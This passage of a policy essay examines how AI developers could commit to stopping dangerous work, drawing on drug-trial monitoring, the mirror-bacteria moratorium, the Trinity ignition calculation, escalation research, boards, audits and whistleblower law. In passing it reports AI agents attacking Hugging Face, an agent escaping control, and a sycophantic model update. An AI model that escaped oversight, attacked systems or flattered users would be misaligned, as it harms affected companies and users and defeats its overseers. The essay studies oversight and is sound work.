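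Whether a patient has died is also easier to agree on than whether most AI thresholds have been met. For example, Anthropic judged that it had met a threshold for faster AI progress as a company, but not with its newest released model. A monitoring committee could not enforce a threshold that left so much to interpretation.

The committee's early access to results may be the easiest part to copy. Pfizer's committee saw the deaths before Pfizer did. AI developers normally see their own test results first and choose what to show outsiders, which is a problem for any proposal that relies on outside evaluators. But even evaluators with full access would not have a regulator with the FDA's power behind them, because US AI developers, unlike drug companies, don't need a regulator's approval to sell their products.

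Committees overseeing AI models would also have less time. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports that Pfizer's trial enrolled its first patient in August 2004. The trial took more than two years to reveal the danger. OpenAI began selling a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra within two months. To catch a harm that builds up slowly, a committee would have to follow users across several versions of a model. The developer could then argue that the version responsible was no longer on sale.

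## Acting on an argument before any accident: mirror bacteria and atmospheric ignition

Pfizer gave up torcetrapib after patients had died, and OpenAI first paused its agents after they had attacked another company. Waiting for an accident makes no sense if nobody could reverse it. In 2024 a group of biologists argued that nobody should ever build mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. In 1942 physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and they built it after calculating that it would not.

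### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. Handedness matters because these molecules work by fitting together. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala explains in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

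In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. But chemists can already make long stretches of mirror DNA and large working mirror proteins. Enzymes in the body do not easily break down such molecules, so drugs made from them could last longer, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria*. Other researchers are trying to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts. If they succeed, somebody could use the same method with mirror parts.

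Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a paper in the journal *Science*, argue that the resistance that makes mirror molecules useful would make mirror bacteria dangerous. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Food: mirror bacteria could not digest many natural nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and the common bacterium *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Engineers could also give a mirror bacterium the ability to use ordinary glucose.
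2. Infection: bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually kills them. It recognises many of them by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting-up that lets immune cells display them, and did not reliably provoke antibodies.
3. Spread: the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators and natural antibiotics might also fail against them.
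4. Permanence: people could make mirror antibiotics or mirror viruses, but could not deploy them across whole ecosystems fast enough.

Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". The experiments behind this conclusion used separate molecules, so they support parts of the argument but do not test it as a whole.

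### Would-be builders come out against it

The paper has 38 authors. Stanford Report's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024) lists synthetic biologists among them, along with specialists in immunology, ecology, evolution and biosecurity. They include the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, as well as Craig Venter and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI). JCVI says in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it received no funding for the work. Creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of the authors, and most were at first sceptical that the risk was serious.

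A technical report of almost 300 pages accompanied the paper so that other scientists could check each step of the argument. As Hanks reports, it warns that losing a few important species could disrupt whole ecosystems, and that releasing mirror viruses would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing this.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" considers built-in safeguards and rejects them as a solution. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, so that it would starve outside the laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat this protection. Although several such dependencies would make an escape less likely, anyone who obtained the bacterium could deliberately remove them, and other laboratories could copy the method and leave them out. The paper therefore recommends that nobody create mirror organisms, even with safeguards, unless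 compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also asks funders to refuse such work and calls for preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins.

The authors who had hoped to build mirror bacteria gave up a long-term goal but little of their current work. Szostak says in *The story of mirror life* (2025) that the goal is "probably quite some ways off", and estimates range from 10 to 50 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost of reaching it at about half a billion dollars. The authors' paper recommends no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for other purposes, and says that much research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. Their decision is comparable to an AI developer abandoning a model well before pretraining.

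Several of the people who noticed the danger of mirror bacteria could also decide what their own laboratories would do, so they did not have to go through managers. But they could not stop anyone else from doing the work. Their decision will be tested hardest if mirror bacteria become cheap to make and a younger researcher sees a use for them.

### Doubts about the danger and the limits

Michael Kay, one of the authors, said there was not yet enough information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be", according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. A sceptic can add that every step of the argument has to hold. Mirror bacteria might lose the competition for food, a disadvantage the authors acknowledge, and some of the body's defences, such as stomach acid, do not depend on handedness. If each of the four steps has a 50 per cent chance of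 being right, the chance that all four are right is about 6 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is 1 in 10,000.

The lower figure would be well within the 1 per cent limit in the earlier example of a new AI agent, which assumed a harm 100 times as large as the benefit. But Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria would bring little benefit, because chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. If the possible harm were 100,000 times the benefit, society should accept a risk of only about 1 in 100,000. Their case therefore depends on the small benefit as well as on the biology, and it would be weaker if mirror bacteria had a medical use that nothing else could serve.

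The proposed limits could be criticised as too strict or too loose. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins, could make mirror drugs more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The paper does not say whether its limits cover mirror ribosomes, and a chemist working on drugs could reasonably object if they did. But the limits exempt ordinary synthetic cells, which lets researchers develop most of the methods needed to build mirror bacteria.

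The authors asked other experts to challenge their analysis. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* announced meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to examine the findings and discuss what to do. One of the authors, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, also took the argument to the American Society for Microbiology's 2025 conference.

### The worry about setting fire to the air

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists in Berkeley to assess whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller pointed out that air is mostly nitrogen, and that two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. A bomb might heat the air enough to start this reaction, which would then heat the surrounding air and spread across the planet.

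Oppenheimer took the worry seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, his superior. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely", he recalled in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe said this quickly convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer when he returned.

Compton never saw Bethe's calculations, or the better ones that Konopinski made later, and kept worrying, according to Bethe. Compton wrote in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer had concluded that experiments would be needed to confirm that the air could not ignite. But when the first bomb exploded at the Trinity site in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame did provide evidence about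 how quickly the fireball would lose energy, according to Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

At the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. When the bomb went off, another physicist, Emilio Segrè, briefly thought it had, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (2025).

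### How the physicists calculated the answer

The fullest surviving calculation is a secret report, LA-602, that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, 13 months after Trinity. Its basic idea is simple. A reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The average gain per second for each nitrogen nucleus is

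gain = ½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in each cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. Q is the energy from one reaction, assumed to be 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) in the report. σ is the cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another, and the angle brackets mean an average over all collisions.

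Since nobody had measured σ, the report assumes that every collision causes a reaction and uses the full geometric area of the nuclei, 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. This greatly exaggerates the danger, because nuclei repel each other and most collisions at lower temperatures end without fusion. At a temperature of 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, the formula gives an energy gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

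The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays as they pass nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The report calls the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It stays above 1 at every temperature, but falls to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, which the report calls "disquieting". According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, which is tens of thousands of times cooler than 10 MeV.

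The amount of air matters too, because in a small fireball the fast particles would escape before they heated their surroundings. A ball of air with a radius of 50 metres, roughly the scale considered in the report, contains about 2 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei. Each nucleus needs about 15 MeV to reach a temperature of 10 MeV, so the total is 3 × 10³² MeV. The Trinity bomb released about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so heating the ball would take the energy of some 600,000 such bombs, even if none of it were wasted.

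In a fireball that large, X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and carry away still more energy. The report's summary says this would make a chain reaction impossible, but its final paragraphs say only that it is "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread, and they allow a distant possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They also warn that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through shock and radioactivity. The report recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support.

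Assuming the worst about each known reaction does not protect against one nobody has thought of. Wiescher and Langanke note that the report left out the reaction between nitrogen and the bomb's neutrons. That reaction could not ignite the air, but in later bomb tests it doubled the share of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere.

An accelerator for measuring nitrogen fusion began operating at Oak Ridge in 1952, the year the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction under any circumstances.

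### The story of an agreed risk

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton seemed to say he had decided in advance that the physicists would stop if the chance of destroying the world was above a certain figure, and that their calculations put it slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the figure as three in a million, while Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

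If the story were true, it would be an early precommitment about a possible catastrophe. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone corresponds to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

But there are good reasons to doubt it. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a question of probability. Nautilus adds that many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoirs almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. The type of calculation is another reason for doubt, because LA-602 compares a loss with a gain, and a safety factor of 1.6 does not translate into any particular probability of disaster.

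To get a probability, the physicists would have had to estimate the chance that they had made a mistake. Suppose they thought the chance of a serious error was 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the air would ignite if they had made one was 1 in 100. The total risk would be 10 in a million, more than three times the supposed limit, however reassuring the calculation was.

Bethe sounded less certain soon after the war than he did later. He told a Senate committee then that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely", Time reported. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that Trinity had posed a greater risk of ignition than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

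### Why the biologists stopped and the physicists went on

The physicists continued mainly because they believed, correctly, that they had refuted the warning. Nobody knows whether they would have stopped if the calculation had confirmed the danger, but their circumstances would have made stopping much harder than it was for the biologists. AI developers share some of each group's circumstances.

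| Condition | Mirror bacteria | Atomic bomb | AI developer facing a theoretical objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | At least ten years | Three years from the first warning | Often months, and sometimes the model already exists |
| Money and careers at stake | A long-term ambition | A huge wartime project | The company's main product |
| Rival | No laboratory close to success | Germany, or so the physicists feared | Several companies a few months apart |
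| Ways to check the argument safely | Tests on separate mirror molecules | Calculation, and measurements of single reactions | Small models and simulations, which may not predict larger ones |
| People able to refute it | Scientists in many fields, working from a public report | Members of the project | Mostly employees, or outsiders who need the company's permission |

The Manhattan Project physicists had reason to hurry because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. German scientists doubted that they could build one in time to affect the war, and Germany put most of its effort into rockets, but the physicists could not know this. AI companies face a similar problem when they have to judge a competitor's progress from rumours.

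When an accident would kill everyone, a developer that stops is safe only if its rivals stop too. If the air could have ignited, a German bomb would have been as dangerous as an American one. To persuade the Germans to stop, the American physicists would have had to share their calculation with the enemy. The biologists could publish their argument, so it reached every laboratory that might have tried to build mirror bacteria. An AI company that abandons a design because of a theoretical danger also has a strong reason to publish its argument, although doing so may reveal to competitors which design it had found promising.

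Nobody independent of the bomb project checked the calculation before Trinity. Bethe led the project's theoretical division, and Konopinski had held a fellowship under him. Teller, who had raised the alarm, helped write the final refutation while promoting the hydrogen bomb, which the same objection threatened. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who was not a nuclear physicist, wrote to Bethe with a similar worry about an underwater test. He thought that to an outsider, the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. His letter reached the general in charge, but there is no clear sign it changed anything.

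The physicists' lack of independence did no harm in this case because they could replace an unknown number with the most dangerous value it could plausibly have and still get a reassuring answer. This left little room for wishful thinking. Many objections to AI designs can't be checked this way, because they don't depend on a number that developers could set to its worst value. For example, good test results cannot refute Bostrom's warning about weak systems with bad goals. An objection to a less readable architecture like the one reported in Astra is easier to study, because developers can measure how much a monitor misses, but nobody knows the most it could miss with the next, larger model.

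AI developers can still borrow part of the method. To test whether an agent could escape, they can assume that it will try and check whether their safeguards would stop it. If they would, the developers don't have to settle whether the agent would try. If not, the developers know what to fix or measure first.

### Arguments and accidents as reasons to stop

An accident is harder to dispute than an argument, because it proves that the design can fail in at least one way. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI could claim that such an attack was only theoretical. But accidents come late, when a company has already spent its money, and they draw attention to the route that particular failure took. The agent that escaped in September, for example, took a different route from those in July.

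An argument can give people reason to abandon a whole design before it harms anyone, as the argument about mirror bacteria did. But arguments are easy to make, and many are wrong. Suppose a developer hears 20 independent objections to its plans, each with a 1 per cent chance of being right. There is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one is right, so the developer should not dismiss them all, even though it cannot abandon a design for every one.

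Checking an objection usually takes much less work than abandoning a design. Bethe's first answer took him a short time and showed which objection deserved more work. The physicists also knew that measuring the rate at which nitrogen nuclei fuse would do the most to settle the matter, but the bomb project tested its weapon years before making that measurement. An AI developer could name the equivalent measurement when it first hears an objection and refuse to go further until it has the result.

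## Which institutional designs make stopping more likely

A developer can decide in advance which findings would make it stop work, but it still has to follow that rule when it makes such a finding. Researchers have tested what helps managers follow such rules, mostly with products that were losing money but not harming anyone.

### Experiments on stopping a losing project

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to stop putting money into a losing project. Three worked best:

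- Making a bad outcome less threatening to the person who decides.
- Setting a minimum target, with a change of policy if the project misses it.
- Judging people by how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out.

Other studies give weaker support for two of these designs. In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate the benefit of judging people by how they make decisions. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, found no effect, and tried again with a stronger version. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists the replication as failed. In a 1989 test inside a working organisation, Dunegan and colleagues found no support for the idea that reducing the risk of failure limits escalation. They found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who had not made the first one.

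In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior executives to consider a product launch and later gave them figures showing that the company would do better to withdraw the product. Between 45 and 100 per cent of the executives carried on, depending on the condition, according to Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) in *Stuck in the Past*. When the researchers gave the later figures to 20 academic experts, all of them chose to stop.

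Boulding, Morgan and Staelin then tested five ways to improve managers' decisions. Giving managers better information did little. Asking them to write their own stopping rule at launch also did little, because they found it hard to set a sensible one and some later ignored it. Stopping was more common when somebody else had set the rule before the launch, and slightly more common still when a new person made the second decision. None of the five brought persistence down to the level of the control group, in which 27 of 41 managers stopped.

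Anthropic's original promise to pause was closer to the rules that did little, because the company wrote it, interpreted it and could revise it. The stopping boundaries in drug trials are closer to the rules that helped.

### Why a new decision maker is only a partial remedy

A new decision-maker has no earlier choice to defend, but may still have a high opinion of the project. Biyalogorsky and colleagues tried to separate these two influences in an experiment with 142 business students and managers. Some participants decided whether a company in a story should spend $2.5 million on launching an improved valve for lorries, and learned that success would put them on the fast track to senior management. Others gave their opinions anonymously to a boss, who made the decision. In the story, these participants then spent two years on another project.

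Both groups then read that the valve had won a much smaller market share than expected because of a production fault that nobody could fix. The company would make more by selling the machinery than by continuing. Even so, 68 of the 130 people in the analysis chose to continue.

Participants who had started with a high opinion of the valve judged the new evidence too favorably. They also began giving more weight to what had gone well and less to what had gone badly. The researchers concluded that early optimism drives escalation, even in people who didn't make the first decision.

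The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Responsibility for the launch multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3. When the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about the product, the figure was about 2.2 but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of responsibility.

If early optimism is enough to create commitment, a director who has listened to a year of enthusiastic presentations lacks the independence of a new decision maker. Newcomers can also take on a predecessor's commitment. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who inherited 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, a president of his own party, and had 537,000 there near the end of his administration.

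### When a stopping rule backfires

When a project narrowly misses the minimum set by a stopping rule, the rule can encourage people to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave a similar valve case to 128 business students in one experiment and 129 in a second. Some read that the product had to keep a minimum market share, and others read nothing about a minimum. For everyone, the product's share ended just below that minimum, at 23.75 per cent against 25 in the first experiment and 9.5 against 10 in the second. The table shows how many chose to continue.

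| Who decided | Minimum share | Continued with a rule | Continued without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who launched the product | 25% | 77% | 67% |
| A newcomer | 25% | 69% | 35% |
| The person who launched the product | 10% | 65% | 60% |
| A newcomer | 10% | 56% | 25% |

The rule made little difference to people who had launched the product, but it roughly doubled the share of newcomers who continued. Liang argues that the minimum became a new, easier goal, so participants stopped comparing the product with the company's original hopes and noticed that it had nearly reached the minimum.

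Some participants who kept the product may have been reasoning sensibly. They could have taken a minimum of 25 per cent to mean that the company would be content with 25 per cent, which would make 23.75 only slightly disappointing. But in the second experiment the instructions said that a product below the minimum should be terminated, and more than half of the participants given that rule still kept it.

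People can ignore a stopping rule that nobody enforces. Suppose an AI company says it will not release an agent that breaks its restrictions in more than 1 per cent of tests, and the result is 1.1 per cent. Its managers will be tempted to treat the agent as nearly ready. The company could reduce that temptation by deciding beforehand what must follow a narrow failure, such as a month's delay and new tests, and by having someone outside the project confirm that it happened.

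### The power to dismiss a chief executive

A board with a veto can stop a project even when the people who run it want to continue. OpenAI's board used the most drastic form of this power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, so its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission and not to investors.

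Altman returned within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned. The crisis also put at risk a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, in which many of those employees expected to sell shares. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats.

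The episode is weak evidence about how OpenAI treated safety warnings. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused it, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the board's trouble began with warnings not reliably reaching it. McCauley, another director, had learned of the GPT-4 trial in India only by chance.

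The episode does show that a legal power is of little use if staff and investors can make using it unbearable. The board also had to ask a great deal of them. It removed a popular leader, gave almost no public explanation, and left employees to weigh a vague charge against the risk to their savings. Delaying one product by a month would have cost them much less, and directors could have defended it with a test result.

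### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee with a narrower power in May 2024. Altman was a member until that September, when the committee became an independent group of directors that could delay a release. Its chairman was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to accept the arrangement, and they secured several conditions. The foundation's safety and security committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, received a seat on the foundation's board and the right to observe meetings of the company's board, but he did not become a director of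 the company.

The committee's freedom to act before a model crosses a threshold matters for warnings like the one about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when testers sensed a problem but had no measurement of it. The committee can act on such a warning only if it hears about it. Directors who receive a summary prepared by the people who want to launch may be no better informed than the executives who approved that update.

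A veto on releases also comes late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, long before anyone would have asked a committee to approve a launch. And a company can bypass a reviewer, as Microsoft reportedly did with the Indian trial. OpenAI could make this harder by building a technical lock, similar to Control Room's check, that kept a model from serving customers until the committee had approved it.

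Outsiders can't tell how often the committee has used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The committee could publish yearly counts of the launches it reviewed, delayed and refused without revealing anything about the models. Several refusals would be good evidence that its approval is not a formality. Zero refusals would be harder to interpret, since executives might be withdrawing weak proposals before the committee saw them.

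### Internal audit separate from research

Internal auditors are employees who check whether their company does what it said it would do. They normally report to the board, so that a head of research can't suppress their findings or cut their pay. Their work mainly addresses the fifth question, whether anybody carried out the decision.

Auditors are meant to find faults like Anthropic's 11-month failure to filter its contractors' conversations. An auditor could have found this one without knowing anything about biological weapons, by listing every route through which people could reach the model and trying a forbidden request on each.

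The list of routes matters because checking every route finds small gaps that random checks can miss. If 1 per cent of conversations lack a filter, an auditor who examines 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unfiltered conversation. If only 1 in 10,000 lacks a filter, the chance falls to 3 per cent.

If auditors had also run a surprise emergency drill at OpenAI, they would probably have found the broken automatic stop before an agent escaped in September 2026.

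Internal audit is much less useful when the rules are at fault. An auditor who reviewed the GPT-4o update could have confirmed that OpenAI had run every required test, because no rule required a test for sycophancy. Auditors also depend on the company for their salaries and own shares in it. Reporting to the board protects them from the head of research, but the board may also want good news before a stock market listing.

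### Protection for staff who report a danger

If managers block a warning, the person who noticed the danger needs another way to raise it. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been restricting one such way, public criticism by former employees. Employees who left had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

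Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise. The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

The next month, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime, while many of the risks that worried them didn't involve breaking the law. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous might therefore have had no legal protection for saying so.

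California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. A developer may not punish certain employees for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if the developer has not committed a crime. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported a concern every month, and summarise the reports for their directors every quarter. The quarterly summaries address the second question, because concerns then reach the board whether or not a manager thinks they are important.

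The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not be covered. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the reviewers' objections to Bard would not have qualified, nor would a feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off. The law also does not give employees a general right to talk to journalists. The public learned through such conversations in November 2026 that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their unreleased models were too dangerous to sell.

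Companies reasonably object that a broader right would let any employee who lost an argument publish trade secrets. Protecting employees who report to a regulator addresses most of this objection, if the regulator has staff who can understand a technical complaint. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports, which should give the first indication of whether employees use the law.

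### Evaluators who work inside the company

An outside evaluator who works inside the company can notice a problem that employees have missed or grown used to, and can report it without asking a manager's permission. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

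Embedded evaluators resemble the monitoring committee in a drug trial, but they see only what the developer lets them see, and the developer can ignore them more easily than Pfizer could have ignored its committee. They will have similar influence only if someone with power over the developer hears what they find.

Evaluators' terms of access limit the problems they can find. None of the four evaluators in OpenAI's first arrangement can read internal messages, so with the GPT-4o update they would have missed the Slack channel where, according to employees, colleagues were discussing sycophancy.

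Financial dependence on a developer can weaken evaluators even when they have good access. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer will be reluctant to write a report that could end the contract. Long contracts that the developer can't cancel early would help, and so would a common fund that pays all the evaluators. The contract should also specify what evaluators may publish and how soon. If the developer can hold back a report for six months, it may have replaced the model before the public learns of the danger.

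However, each additional person who can read a company's code and messages could leak them or have a laptop stolen. Evaluators who spend years beside a team may also come to share its optimism, and the valve experiment suggests that this alone could distort their judgment. Rotating evaluators every year or two would limit that problem but increase the risk of leaks and theft.

### Rules that bind rivals together

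All of these designs act on one company, so they don't answer the objection that a developer who stops alone only lets a less careful one take the lead. Amodei's essay therefore also called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for countries to cooperate. Employees wrote about the same issue in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The common limits Pachocki proposed in November would apply to every leading developer.

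A shared rule can make pausing less costly. In the earlier example of a developer with a rival one month behind, waiting three months cost 6 in sales and another 40 from customers who moved to the rival. If both have to wait, neither takes the other's customers, and the cost falls to 6. That is less than the 15 the developer would lose in trust by breaking its promise, so it would rather wait.

The same rule makes secret cheating attractive. A developer that carries on while its rival waits saves 6 and can win 40 from the rival's customers, a gain of 46. If the total penalty for cheating is 100, it deters a purely selfish developer only when the chance of getting caught is above 46 per cent. Shared rules work best between companies that want to slow down but don't because they fear each other, while inspectors will be needed for companies that want to win whatever the consequences.

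Laws can mandate some of the inspection. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires audits. An audit law can apply to both careful and careless developers, so a company that opens its records is not at a disadvantage.

An audit's effect depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the law only requires auditors to check whether a company followed its own safety policy, the company can pass by weakening the policy first. Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its policy in February 2026, so an auditor applying the new policy in March could not have faulted the company for lacking one. Such an audit could still catch lapses like the missing filters. To make stopping more likely, the law would also need a minimum standard that companies can't rewrite, or a rule that a failed audit blocks the next launch.

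The choice of auditor also matters. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts, earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and another $27 million for other work. A regulator could reduce such conflicts of interest by assigning auditors to developers and forbidding the auditors to sell those developers anything else.

### Objections to shared limits

Limits on AI development are easier to enforce when inspectors can check them without trusting the company's account, which partly answers the objection that nobody could enforce them. Inspectors can more easily see whether a data centre is running a very large training job than judge whether safeguards are "adequate". A simple limit on training will stop some harmless work and miss some dangerous work, but negotiators may have to accept a cruder rule to get one that can be verified, and leave the finer judgments to evaluators.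 Pachocki wants outside bodies to enforce the limits, but OpenAI has not settled which bodies.

Agreements between AI companies to delay new models may be illegal, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. If the leading American companies privately agreed to delay their next models, customers could complain that they were being denied better products while the companies saved money. The agreement could also keep smaller competitors out. The companies can avoid much of the legal risk if a government sets the limit, because each of them is then obeying a law. They could also ask the US Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement, or ask Congress for an exemption limited to safety. Public rules also let outsiders see whether a limit protects people or only the companies' profits.

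The strongest objection to a permanent national limit is that developers in other countries would continue, but this is a weaker objection to a short pause. If the companies inside an agreement are nine months ahead of everyone outside it, they can wait six months and still be three months ahead. They would have to judge that lead correctly, and a foreign developer could shorten it by stealing a model during the pause. An agreement could require better security first and let members resume if an outsider came close to catching up. That exception would weaken the rule in the same way as OpenAI's clause about rivals, because one careless developer could end the pause for everyone. A longer pause would need the other countries to join.

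*False alarms would stop the whole industry.* Suppose five companies each test a safe model, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a rule stops all five companies if any test raises an alarm. The chance of an unnecessary stop is then about 23 per cent. After two such stops, governments would be under pressure to abolish the rule.

Stopping only the company whose model failed would avoid a false industry-wide stop, but it would bring back the fear of falling behind rivals. It would be better to require the same model to fail a second, independent test before the whole industry stops, which cuts the chance of a false stop to about 1 per cent. However, this lets more dangerous models through, because two tests that each catch 90 per cent of flawed models will both catch only 81 per cent. The company whose model failed the first test could therefore stop at once while its rivals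 continue until the second result arrives, losing a week if the second test takes that long.
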